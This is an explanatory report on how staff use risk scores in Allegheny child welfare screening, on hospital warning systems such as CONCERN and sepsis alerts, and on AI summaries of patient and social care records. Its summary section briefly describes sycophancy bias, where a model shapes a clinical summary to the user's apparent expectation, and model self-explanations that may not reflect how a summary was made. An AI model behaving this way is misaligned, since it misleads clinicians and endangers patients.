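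In a companion study, *"Why Do I Care What's Similar?"*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 of the county's screeners and supervisors ideas for redesigning the tool. Participants most liked ideas that would help them understand the score, control it or give feedback on it. In the workplace interviews, staff had said they wanted to know which relatives had contributed to a score and by how much, and to recalculate it without facts they knew to be irrelevant. In one case the score seemed high mainly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Some also wanted help justifying a decision to the caseworker, who would have to visit the family but never sees the score.

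The staff were less comfortable with ideas that relied on statistics about other families, such as showing what had happened in similar past cases, or counting those cases to indicate how unusual the current one was. The count resembles the warning about unusual patients suggested in the previous section. A developer may consider it a useful signal of uncertainty, but it may seem irrelevant to a screener who has just spoken to the caller.

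Sibyl, an interface that Alexandra Zytek and colleagues developed in 2021 with child welfare screeners in Colorado, shows how much each factor raised or lowered a family's score, which was the first thing the staff wanted. A Sibyl user can check whether the father's record explains a 19, which an Allegheny screener has to guess. The evaluation tested the display's usability rather than outcomes for families, so it can't show whether screeners who see the contributions make better decisions. Sibyl also doesn't change which outcome the score predicts. It can show that a father's record raised the predicted risk of removal, but the screener still has to work out what that means for the child's safety today.

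### What staff did with the score

Most of the staff told Kawakami and colleagues that the score played a minor part in their decisions, and a few said it never changed them, but their behaviour suggests otherwise. One screener who could not recall ever changing a recommendation because of the score then did so in front of the researchers. The screener had been about to recommend against investigating but switched after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to trigger the protocol.

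That screener may have followed the score without trusting it. Staff knew that an analytics team reviewed how often they overrode the high-risk default, and some supervisors and screeners admitted agreeing with the tool against their own judgement. Others avoided overrides because of the paperwork. Staff had also stopped giving feedback because the replies usually explained why the score was right. They believed that they disagreed with the tool less often than before, which an outsider could mistake for growing trust.

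County records confirm that the tool changed decisions. Fogliato and colleagues compared about 12,700 reports from the 19 months before the county introduced it with about 10,900 from the 17 months after. The county went from investigating 65% to 77% of reports whose correct score made investigation the default, and from 61% to 49% of all other reports. The share of investigations that led to services for the family rose from 14% to 17%, so the county does not seem to have become less careful about which reports it investigated.

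The increase remained clear for reports above the high-risk threshold after Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the screener. For reports below the threshold, they found no sign that decisions followed the score more closely than before. The default therefore seems to have influenced staff more than the score did, much as recommendations influenced clinicians more than flags did in the crisis hotline experiment.

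### A fault that tested the staff

A technical fault let researchers test whether screeners notice errors. Until February 2019, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model might count no earlier reports for a family that had five. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct history in the records.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared reports with the same displayed score and similar recorded characteristics. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. They were only about 4 points less likely to investigate when it was too high, and this decrease was not significant among reports without the high-risk default. Fogliato and colleagues similarly found that staff overrode wrong scores in most cases but deferred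 slightly too often when the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval.

The results are encouraging, particularly because a score that is too low could leave a child in danger. But the staff may not have recognised any error, because a screener who sees five earlier reports and ignores the score will also investigate more often than the faulty score suggests. The fault also didn't affect families at random, so those affected may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

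Less reassuringly, the fault lasted about two and a half years in an office where staff regularly puzzled over surprising scores. A list of factors can expose this kind of error. If the screen had shown "earlier reports: 0", a screener with five earlier reports open in another window could have spotted the mistake within minutes.

### Senior and junior screeners

Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners did, but experience did not affect how well staff coped with the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool was introduced, and the 16 junior screeners had started after its introduction. For each extra point on the score, senior screeners were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to investigate, and junior screeners about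 1.1 percentage points more likely.

The difference is small, though it fits Yaniv's finding about knowledgeable people. Senior screeners had also learned the job without a score. They investigated more often overall. At a score of 13, which is close to the average, the model's estimate of their investigation rate is about 6 percentage points higher than for their junior colleagues. Supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of that gap. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of which children were being harmed, so they can't tell which group made better decisions.

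### Did the tool widen or narrow racial disparities?

About 13% of the county's residents are Black, but roughly half of the reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied involved a Black child. Two findings about the tool's effect on this disparity appear to conflict. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, conclude that staff corrected the tool, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool improved the staff's decisions.

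Both can be right because they make different comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points more often Black children were, or would have been, investigated than white children:

| Who decides | Rittenhouse and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool | 10.9 | – |
| Staff with the tool | 7.6 | 9 |
| The tool alone | – | 20 |

Both studies look at staff who have the tool, but Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with staff before its introduction, while Cheng and colleagues compare them with a hypothetical county that investigates whatever the tool rates as risky. Their estimates for staff with the tool differ somewhat because they used different data and methods.

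A tool with a gap of 20 points could narrow the staff's own gap because of how it changed decisions at the top of the scale. Before the tool, among reports that would have scored 18 or more, staff investigated those about Black children about 9 percentage points more often than those about white children. The high-risk default raised the rate for both groups, but more for white children, and the gap shrank to about 3 points. A county that followed the score everywhere would treat equal scores equally, but it would still investigate Black children much more often because their reports tend to have higher scores.

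Staff narrowed that second gap by disregarding records they considered irrelevant. In a blog post about the study, GroupLens (2022) quotes a worker who said that a person's imprisonment ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today." According to the post, workers reduced the disparity whether or not they intended to.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. That is true, but the comparison is relevant to any agency thinking of pressing its staff to override the tool less often.

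Their own finding also needs some caution. Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan helped build the tool, as the article discloses. The overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced but then partly returned, and the reduction lasted only among the highest-risk reports. Fogliato and colleagues, who used fewer reports and a shorter period, found no significant change in disparities after the tool's introduction. They agree, however, that staff with the tool produced smaller disparities than the tool alone would have.

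A county could also narrow the gap by neglecting children of both races equally, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved. To check this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted cases in which staff declined to investigate a report and the county removed a child involved from home within six months. The rate of these misses fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Removal is the best measure available, but the agency and the courts decide which children to remove, so any bias in their decisions affects the measure.

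The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued more broadly in a 2023 audit of the tool that design choices that seem technical, such as counting a family's past contact with jail or behavioural health services, are policy decisions about whom the county should investigate. Parents cannot undo that history however well they care for their children now. The county says in its own documents that the tool adds information and does not replace professional judgement. This describes the middle of the scale well, where staff are free to ignore the score, but is less accurate at the top, where county policy is to investigate by default unless a supervisor objects.

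### Scores without a default

Other agencies have shown staff a score without attaching a default to it. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a score from 1 to 20 in December 2021. Each score had a colour and a label from "very low" to "very high". The model used 460 factors to predict removal within two years and, by design, did not use the current report. Small teams had an hour to discuss up to four reports, and managers told them to treat the score as one more piece of information.

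Because of a limitation in the county's software, only teams that met in the morning could see the score, which created a natural experiment with afternoon teams as the comparison group. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the remaining ones to a less intrusive track. Decisions about high-risk reports did not change, and the effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often. Staff may have learned from the score, or they may have been looking at it without changing how they made decisions.

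The evidence is weaker than the design suggests. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. To tell whether the tool caused this gap, the researchers needed to compare it with the gap between the two sessions before the introduction. The abstract describes this comparison, but the researchers acknowledge in their limitations that unreliable timestamps made it impossible. The direction of the effect also depends on the analysis. In the raw figures, teams that used the score investigated more cases than those that didn't (46% against 39%), but the statistical models indicate that they investigated fewer.

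A second analysis compared reports just above and just below the boundaries between labels, where the underlying risk was almost the same. Most boundaries made no difference to whether reports were investigated. Crossing from an orange "high" to a red "very high" made investigation more likely. Workers may have treated the red label as an unofficial recommendation, although managers had deliberately not specified an action for any colour. Crossing from "very low" to "low" made investigation less likely, which is hard to explain.

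The study with the strongest design is a Colorado trial in which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether child protection workers could see a risk score. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Access also narrowed racial disparities, but only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the trial is weak evidence of what would happen in Allegheny.

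The workers achieved this without simply following the score. In an early analysis of the trial, those who could see it became less likely to investigate families with high scores and more likely to investigate families with low ones. This may be because the score covered the family's history, which left the workers free to concentrate on what the caller had reported. Measuring only how often the workers agreed with the tool would have led to the conclusion that it had failed.

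## Why did clinicians take up some hospital warning systems and not others?

Hospital warning systems are designed to identify patients who are about to get worse, and some recalculate each patient's risk several times an hour. Clinicians can usually ignore the result. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic sepsis model in 2023. But Katharine Henry and colleagues found in 2022 that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of the alerts from TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University.

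Visible risk factors could explain part of a difference in uptake, but the systems also differ in accuracy, how many alerts they produce and whose job it is to respond.

### A coloured circle on the patient list

CONCERN, the system with the green, yellow and red circles, has the most complete evidence. It relies on the extra entries that nurses make when they are worried about a patient, which can appear long before the patient's vital signs change. Other staff rarely read those entries, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. With paper charts, a nurse could clip a coloured sheet to the front to draw attention. CONCERN turns the pattern of entries into a signal that the whole team can see.

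The signal is not very specific. In *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) explain that "deterioration" covers emergency team calls, cardiac arrest, sepsis, unplanned transfer to intensive care and death. The circle doesn't distinguish between these or give a probability, a time horizon or a recommended action. Red means the patient is already showing signs of deterioration. The developers consider yellow arguably the most important colour, presumably because clinicians still have time to act.

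The developers set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow, to limit alert fatigue, in which staff see so many alerts that they stop responding. A 30-bed ward would usually have at most one red circle and six or seven yellow ones. A colour is therefore closer to a rank than to a fixed level of risk, much like the Allegheny score.

The dashboard behind the circle covers five categories: how often nurses take vital signs, how often they write notes, what the notes say, how often they comment on vital signs, and which medicines they give or withhold. It also shows how the patient's risk level has changed over 72 hours. The display doesn't interrupt anyone because the circle stays in the patient list.

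The developers originally chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, partly because clinicians in focus groups had said explainability was important. It was also the easiest kind of model to run on one hospital group's computers. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) instead describes a gradient-boosted model, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret. The developers seem to have decided that a dashboard could provide enough explanation without an interpretable model.

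### Trust through agreement

Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had used the CONCERN warning system for between one and six months. They compared its output with their own impression of the patient, and many trusted it less when the two didn't match. One nurse said that a green circle beside a patient she was worried about could damage her trust. Nobody asked for a statistic on the system's accuracy, but when the interviewer suggested one, clinicians said it would help.

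A mismatch did less harm when clinicians treated the circle as one piece of information among many. One patient's circle turned yellow only because unrelated care required a lot of charting, but the physician was still glad of the prompt to look. Clinicians who relied less on the circle also felt less need for a detailed explanation of it.

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found the same habit at a Danish online clinic. Five psychologists there tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The display showed how uncertain each prediction was and the factors for and against it. One psychologist said of the model, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," then wondered whether they might both be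 wrong.

Clinicians who trust a tool because its output matches their own judgment can end up trusting the wrong tool. Suppose a nurse judges 80% of patients correctly. A perfect tool would match the nurse's judgment for about 80% of patients, while a tool that repeated the nurse's judgment would match it for all of them. A nurse who went by agreement would trust the second tool more, although it makes all the nurse's mistakes and adds no information.

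CONCERN runs some risk of this because its model learns from what nurses do. If a worried nurse checks a patient every half hour and then sees the circle turn red, it may have turned red partly because of those checks. The same problem limits a review of 37 patients' records that Rossetti describes, in which clinicians agreed with CONCERN in 36 cases. The result suggests that CONCERN doesn't often make obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show how often CONCERN detects something that clinicians miss.

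The nurse's concern is new information to a doctor who hasn't met the patient. Several clinicians told Schwartz and colleagues that they would probably rely on such a system more at night, when they cover many patients they don't know well. But they also have the weakest impressions of these patients to compare with the circle, so agreement between the two is least useful as a test of the tool when clinicians most want its help.

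In one case in the Danish study, a visible factor helped in a better way, by directing a psychologist to a fact in the record that anyone could check. The invented patient had low scores on all the questionnaires, and several psychologists found the case difficult. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to a single answer in which the patient had reported having one, which one psychologist had missed ("Oh, didn't see that").

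The psychologists also noticed that the model lacked the free text that patients write about themselves. They were willing to let it send clear cases to an interview, but not to let it turn anyone away. However, Kelly and colleagues observed only invented cases during interviews, so their study shows what the psychologists were prepared to accept but not what they would do after a year of routine use.

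### One factor and one action

Many of the clinicians who used CONCERN wanted to know which single thing had changed the colour. One physician wanted to see "the vital signs or the whatever that is making the score change." The dashboard can't fully show this, because a prediction that combines many small signals may have no single cause. Schwartz and colleagues think the clinicians expected CONCERN to work like a written rule, in which one abnormal value triggers one alert.

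What the dashboard does show is mostly the nurses' concern, so a CONCERN explanation is in effect advice to talk to the nurse.

The clinicians disagreed about recommended actions, and at least one physician's comments supported both sides. This physician wanted a rule such as "if the score is above this, do that", which would have increased confidence in the system. But the same physician had a clear plan for any circle that wasn't green: open the patient's chart, look for a change such as a faster pulse, then visit the patient and ask the nurses whether they were worried. Others also treated a colour as a reason to investigate. The circle therefore prompted staff to investigate without specifying what to check, which may be enough for those who already know.

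These views came from a small group with limited experience of the system, none of whom worked in intensive care. They also knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have made them more polite.

### When nurses write for the score

Some nurses told Schwartz and colleagues that they had changed or would change their documentation to make CONCERN's circle match their view of the patient. One tried to include things that counted toward the score, but it didn't always change, and she wondered whether the fault was hers. Nurses are used to falls scales in which they enter the points themselves, but with CONCERN they knew that their entries affected the score without knowing exactly how.

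A nurse who adds a comment because she is worried isn't necessarily gaming the system, since it exists to communicate nurses' concern. But the model learned its weights from the records of nurses who weren't writing for it. If nurses all started adding comments about mildly worrying patients, a comment would become weaker evidence of danger, and more circles would turn yellow. The developers also intended CONCERN to work without extra paperwork.

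Ordinary care can affect the score too. If Mrs Doyle's nurse measured her blood pressure lying and standing several times in an afternoon to help prevent a fall, the extra readings could make her appear to be deteriorating. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher interviewed in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, adds that charting habits vary between units and between nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, staff may take vital signs on time but enter them much later, so the signal could arrive late just when patients are sickest.

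Showing staff the factors behind a score makes it easier for them to change the score deliberately. A nurse who sees "vital sign comment frequency" on a dashboard, for example, knows that writing more of these comments could affect the score. Allegheny County hid its factors to prevent this, but its staff still guessed at them. Nurses using CONCERN had better information about the factors but still weren't sure how to influence the result.

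### What happened to CONCERN's patients

The main trial of CONCERN appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to display the circles or continue usual care. About 33,000 patients stayed on units with the circles and 28,000 on the others. NEJM Journal Watch reported in-hospital death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

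*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778) after adjustment for differences between patients. This means the death rate on CONCERN units was about 36% lower at any given point in a patient's stay. Patients on those units also went home more than half a day sooner on average and had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

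They were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, although the trial's protocol had listed fewer unplanned transfers among its aims. The researchers interpret the transfers as timely rescues. That is plausible given that deaths fell, but it also means that the benefit required more intensive care beds.

Rossetti's evidence on timing comes from 54 patients whose CONCERN level rose in the 48 hours before they moved to intensive care, and who moved before doctors confirmed sepsis. All those who died had moved at least 36 hours after the rise. Each hour of delay was associated with 28% higher odds of death. Over ten hours, that would multiply the odds by about 12, which is too much for delay alone to plausibly explain. The group is small, and patients who moved late may have been more likely to die for other reasons.

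The trial is much stronger evidence. Death is hard to misjudge, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the CONCERN units started with healthier patients. But staff knew whether they had the circles, so the accompanying training and attention could explain some of the benefit. Rossetti, who led the trial, is also a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

Every unit that had the circle also had the dashboard, so the trial can't show whether the visible factors contributed or whether the circle alone would have saved as many lives. The equity analysis found no significant difference in how often clinicians opened the dashboard by patients' sex, race, ethnicity or language, but it did not show whether opening it led to better decisions.

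The same analysis found a larger reduction in deaths among patients whose main language wasn't English (hazard ratio 0.419). This is a little surprising because the system depends on documentation, and nurses in a related analysis wrote slightly fewer comments about such patients. Perhaps a visible warning helps most when patients struggle to explain that they feel worse.

### Three sepsis alerts

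Systems that predict sepsis are more specific than CONCERN about the outcome, but this did not guarantee that clinicians would use them.

TREWS presents an alert in the patient's record, shows the signs that led to it and asks the clinician to record whether the patient seems to have an infection. It then helps the clinician track treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS followed an older pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ trouble. The old rule was completely readable, so the hospital gave up some transparency when it moved to machine learning.

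Interviews with 20 TREWS users at the hospital suggested that clinicians could come to trust the system without a deep understanding of machine learning. They relied on their own experience with it, on validation and endorsement by experts, and on a design that left the decision to them.

Patients did better when clinicians responded promptly to TREWS. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that the time to antibiotics was 1.85 hours shorter. But the evidence that TREWS saved lives is weaker than the evidence that clinicians used it, because the study didn't assign alerts at random. Clinicians may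 respond faster when the signs of sepsis are clear or the ward is calm, and those patients might have done better anyway.

At a University of Pennsylvania hospital, an alert for severe sepsis reached staff as a text message. Ginestra and colleagues (2019) surveyed nurses and prescribers (mainly doctors) within six hours of each of 362 alerts:

| Response to the alert | Nurses | Prescribers |
|---|---|---|
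| Found something new about the patient | 24% | 13% |
| Said it changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found it helpful | 42% | 16% |

Only half of the nurses and 30% of the prescribers answered, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, the first row suggests that the alert was unpopular because most staff who responded to it learned nothing new. In a separate evaluation, Giannini and colleagues found that the alert led to slightly more tests and fluids but no significant change in deaths.

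The text message came without a dashboard, and a list of risk factors might have persuaded some of the prescribers. But 40% of them already thought the patient had sepsis when the alert arrived, and a list would mostly have repeated their own reasons.

The Epic sepsis model has the same weakness in a more serious form, because its scores depended largely on signs that clinicians were already worried. Epic sells electronic record systems to hospitals, which can switch on the model and choose the score that triggers an alert. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before they ordered a blood culture.

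CONCERN also learned to detect clinicians' worry, and its patients benefited. The difference may lie in who receives the warning. CONCERN passes a nurse's concern to a doctor who may not know about it, whereas a sepsis alert based on a doctor's test orders goes back to that doctor. Whether information is new depends on the reader, which is why the nurses at Penn could find the same alert more useful than the prescribers did.

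### Sepsis Watch and the nurse on the telephone

Clinicians took up Sepsis Watch even though it didn't explain individual predictions to them, so visible risk factors aren't essential to uptake. Duke University Hospital introduced the system in its emergency department in 2018. It uses deep learning, a method whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow. Sendak and colleagues, who developed it, defended the lack of explanations in a 2020 paper, *"The Human Body Is a Black Box"*. They argued that doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands, provided there is good evidence that the treatments work.

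The team tested Sepsis Watch on Duke's own patients and ran it silently before anyone acted on its output. They also gave staff a one-page sheet describing what the model was for, how well it performed and when not to use it. The sheet was a global explanation, so the model was not completely opaque.

The larger innovation was in staffing. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, who normally go to ward patients whose condition is worsening, watched a screen that sorted emergency patients by risk. When a patient looked likely to have sepsis, the nurse read the record and discussed the case with the emergency doctor by phone. If the doctor agreed, the nurse followed up to make sure treatment happened on time.

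Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this work in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). The nurses had to learn when to call a busy doctor, how to present a risk score without seeming to give orders, and which details from the record to have ready. So the doctor got reasons for taking a warning seriously from a nurse who had looked at the patient's record, not from the model. A nurse can also answer questions and drop a warning that makes no sense.

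Even then, doctors didn't always believe the model. Schwartz and colleagues quote an interview study by Sandhu and colleagues, in which physicians who did not trust an output "still reported paying closer attention" to the patient. That may be enough for a warning system, because a doctor who checks on a patient half an hour earlier has used the tool, even if they would report little trust in it on a questionnaire.

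*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a similar program at the health system Kaiser Permanente, in which nurses working remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients and contacted the rapid response team at the patient's hospital. Mortality within 30 days of an alert was about 16% lower at hospitals with the program than at those still waiting for it. The hospitals introduced the program in stages, so this comparison is stronger evidence than one between prompt and slow responders, but weaker than CONCERN's randomised trial.

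Newer systems still pair predictions with a team. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, a deterioration index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts the rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest risk level. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* quotes the lead author's view that the index lets staff identify patients earlier. At Duke, a newer model went live in May 2025 for adults on step-down units, which care for patients between intensive care and an ordinary ward. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reports that the model updates every 20 minutes and predicts deterioration within the next 12 hours, whereas CONCERN's circle has no explicit time horizon. Before the model went live, Duke checked its predictions against patient outcomes throughout 2024.

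### Accuracy, alert volume and staffing

Clinicians used CONCERN and TREWS, which both show risk factors. Few prescribers valued the Penn text message, which did not show them. Visible factors may have led to uptake, but each difference in response has at least one other plausible explanation.

Poor accuracy could explain much of the Epic model's trouble. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. If a nurse spent ten minutes on every alert, finding each real case would take about 83 minutes. Rossetti reports that 81% of CONCERN's warnings on acute wards were correct, which would mean about 12 minutes per real case. The comparison is rough because the two figures concern different outcomes and patients, but staff would notice a gap that large even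 without seeing a list of risk factors.

Overall accuracy can be misleading, however. Rossetti also gives CONCERN an accuracy of over 97% in intensive care. The other figures on the same slide imply that only about 2.4% of those patients deteriorated, so a model that never warned anyone would have been right 97.6% of the time. In these units, 43% of CONCERN's warnings were correct and it caught 59% of the cases, and these rates would affect whether a nurse found the system useful or annoying.

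Alert volume depends on both accuracy and design. CONCERN's developers decided in advance how many patients would be marked red, and nobody has to dismiss a circle to continue working. A hospital could also show the Epic model's score in a column that doesn't interrupt staff, which might irritate them less without predicting sepsis any better. Acknowledgement rates don't measure the same thing for both designs, since a doctor can see a circle and act on it without the records showing it.

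NHS hospitals in England use NEWS2, which adds up points for vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, so anyone can see where a score came from. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 nevertheless generates many false positives. It is probably widely used more because the Royal College of Physicians recommends it as the standard than because individual nurses trust it.

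Staffing best explains why clinicians took up Sepsis Watch, and it may matter for weaker models too. In a small randomised trial at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed emergency doctors and pharmacists the Epic sepsis model's warnings for some patients but not others. Patients whose warnings were visible received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacists had a clear task when a warning appeared, because they could get antibiotics ready and prompt the doctors. The model seems to have been useful there, although staff elsewhere largely ignored it.

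Some evidence also suggests that sepsis alerts help on average. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system than without one. This result is more encouraging than Sivaraman and colleagues' remark that such systems have generally not changed outcomes. But hospitals that install an alert often improve training and treatment routines at the same time, which could account for some of the benefit.

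Clinicians' involvement in the design may also explain why some systems were taken up. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that this was a major reason TREWS did better than the Epic model, while acknowledging that the two also differed in their training data, prediction targets and institutional support. CONCERN's developers also consulted nurses and doctors throughout. Clinicians who help design a system may get the explanations they want, but they may also get fewer alerts, better timing and colleagues who vouch for the system.

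A hospital could isolate the effect of showing risk factors by giving some units only CONCERN's circle and others the circle with its dashboard. The model, the number of warnings and the staffing would be the same in both groups. Researchers could compare how quickly staff went to see patients after a colour change and how often they ignored false alarms. The system already records when clinicians open the dashboard, so researchers could also check whether any benefit was limited to patients whose factors someone had looked at.

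## What does an AI summary show a professional, and what does it leave out?

The Sepsis Watch nurse at Duke read the patient's record and chose which details to give the doctor. A summarising tool also selects details, but the professional usually sees only the summary and can't ask the tool what it left out.

### From the record to the summary

If the source is a conversation, software must first transcribe the recording. *For the record*, a 2026 review of these tools, distinguishes transcription from writing the record. A transcript should match what people said, whereas writing a record requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

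If the source is a file, someone has to choose which documents the model receives. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a summarising tool from Epic that physicians tested at UC San Diego Health. Its inputs were hospital discharge summaries and the notes of emergency and outpatient physicians. They did not include nurses' notes, which gave CONCERN its early signal.

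The notes also have to fit within the tool's length limit. Language models measure text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and this tool allowed 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, for the notes and the summary together. If Mrs Doyle's 600 pages contain 400 words each, the tool could have taken in about 15 of them. One physician complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Kahl and colleagues point out that newer models accept far more text. GPT-5.1, for example, takes 400,000 tokens, enough for Mrs Doyle's whole file, though longer input costs more and can make the output more confused.

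The tool then adds instructions, called a prompt. The Epic tool used the same prompt for everyone, although emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in a record. Kahl and colleagues think this contributed to the omissions that physicians noticed.

Small changes to a prompt can alter what a summary includes. In a 2024 viewpoint in *JAMA*, Katherine Goodman and colleagues described asking ChatGPT-4 to summarise a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions. The summaries differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia, according to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*. Goodman calls this sycophancy bias, in which a model fits its response to what the user seems to expect. Summaries of the same documents also listed different conditions even when the prompts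 were identical.

The model writes the summary one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token from the prompt, the notes and the words so far, and the software picks one, often with some randomness. The model can copy phrases, but it mostly merges and condenses the notes. Two blood pressure readings, one taken lying down and one standing, might become "her blood pressure drops when she stands" or "some blood pressure problems", or be left out.

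Some tools finish by checking the summary. A second program may compare each statement with the notes, add links to sources or search the record for important facts the summary omits.

### Why there is no list of factors to display

SHAP can explain a prediction because the output is a single number, so a program can measure how far each factor moves it. A summary has no such number. A developer could delete the sleeping tablet from Mrs Doyle's file and generate the summary again, but the wording might have changed even with the tablet left in, and there is no agreed scale for how much a change in wording matters. The model also doesn't give each fact an importance score that the screen could show, and none of the billions of numbers in its calculations represents, on its own, the choice to mention the stairs.

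A nurse could ask the model why the summary left out the drop in blood pressure. The reply might be that the summary focused on the chest infection because that was the reason for admission. This may be true, but the model generates the reply in the same way as the summary, and nothing forces the reply to match the calculations that produced the summary. A different model, given the same file and summary, could generate the same explanation even though it didn't write the summary.

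### Two accurate summaries of the same notes

Suppose Mrs Doyle has gone home, and a council social worker has to decide whether she needs daily care visits. Her file has six recent notes:

> 3 March: Home visit. Mrs Doyle walked to the door with her frame and made tea.
>
> 5 March: Daughter phoned. She has found a saucepan burnt dry on the cooker.
>
> 9 March: Neighbour says she calls in most days and brings shopping.
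>
> 11 March: Mrs Doyle says she slipped in the bathroom last night. She got up by herself and had no injury.
>
> 13 March: GP has stopped the sleeping tablet.
>
> 16 March: Mrs Doyle declined an alarm pendant. She says she is managing well.

One summary might read:

> Mrs Doyle says she is managing well at home. She walks with a frame, makes tea and has a neighbour who calls in most days with shopping. She slipped in the bathroom once but was unhurt and got up by herself. Her GP has since stopped her sleeping tablet.

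Another might read:

> Mrs Doyle slipped in the bathroom on the night of 10 March, five days after her daughter reported a saucepan burnt dry on the cooker. She walks with a frame, and a neighbour brings her shopping. She has declined an alarm pendant.

Every statement in both summaries is true. The first leaves out the saucepan and the pendant. The second leaves out that Mrs Doyle was unhurt and that her GP has stopped the tablet, which probably makes another fall less likely. The words "five days after" also suggest a pattern that nobody recorded. Even the frame reads as a sign of independence in the first summary and of frailty in the second.

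A social worker might close the case after reading only the first summary, but arrange visits that week after reading only the second. Each summary implies a judgement about risk. Unlike the falls tool's 18%, neither makes a forecast that later events could test, so every sentence of the first summary would still be accurate if Mrs Doyle broke her hip in April.

### Four kinds of error

Summaries can go wrong in four main ways. An invention, often called a hallucination, has no basis in the record. An inaccuracy misreports something that the record does contain. An omission leaves out a fact that the reader needed, and shifted emphasis makes true facts seem more or less serious than they are. Source links expose some of these much better than others:

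| Error | Example for Mrs Doyle | What the user finds by following a link |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "She has early dementia." | No note that supports the statement |
| Inaccuracy | "Her GP has increased her sleeping tablet." | A note that contradicts the statement |
| Omission | No mention of the saucepan | Nothing, because there is no statement to click on |
| Shifted emphasis | "Apart from a minor slip, she is independent." | A real slip, which seems to confirm the statement |

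Inaccuracies can be as small as one word. In the San Diego test, a cardiology note called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe", but the summary called it "moderate". *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* describes summaries that listed a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. A user could catch either mistake by opening a link to the right passage and reading it carefully.

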